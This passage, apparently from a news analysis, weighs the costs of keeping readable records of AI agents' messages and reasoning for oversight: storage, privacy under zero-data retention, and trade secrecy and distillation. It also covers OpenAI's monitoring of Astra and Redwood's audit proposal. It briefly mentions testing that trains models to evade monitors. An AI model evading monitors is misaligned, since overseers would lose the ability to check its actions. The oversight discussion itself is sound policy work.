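Storing the text would take little space. At four characters per token, 64,000 tokens take up about 256 kilobytes, so a million such requests would need about 256 gigabytes before compression. Reading it all takes far more resources. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's external use takes "significant compute", though it gives no figure, and that the checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Outside testing would add to the resources needed, especially if it involved training models to evade monitors.

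Keeping records can also conflict with privacy. Some of OpenAI's business customers use a zero-data-retention option, which means the company doesn't store their data. A rule requiring developers to keep every agent's messages would need an exception for these customers, or a way for them to hold the records themselves.

Trade secrecy is the harder objection, because competitors could train their own models on readable reasoning and instructions, a practice called distillation. OpenAI hasn't explained why it encrypts agents' instructions, but many developers suspect it wants to prevent distillation. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible a reason, because OpenAI already uses encryption to pass a model's intermediate work between requests without storing readable text on its servers.

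Giving every customer a readable copy would leave a company exposed to distillation, because a competitor can also be a customer. This is less of a concern if only a few outside experts get access, under confidentiality rules. Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies this. It also allows redactions and, like Sheffield and colleagues, suggests reporting serial depth only relative to an open model's, which would reveal little about how a design works. But an auditor's general report on the company wouldn't contain the actual instruction that a customer would need when investigating a deleted file.
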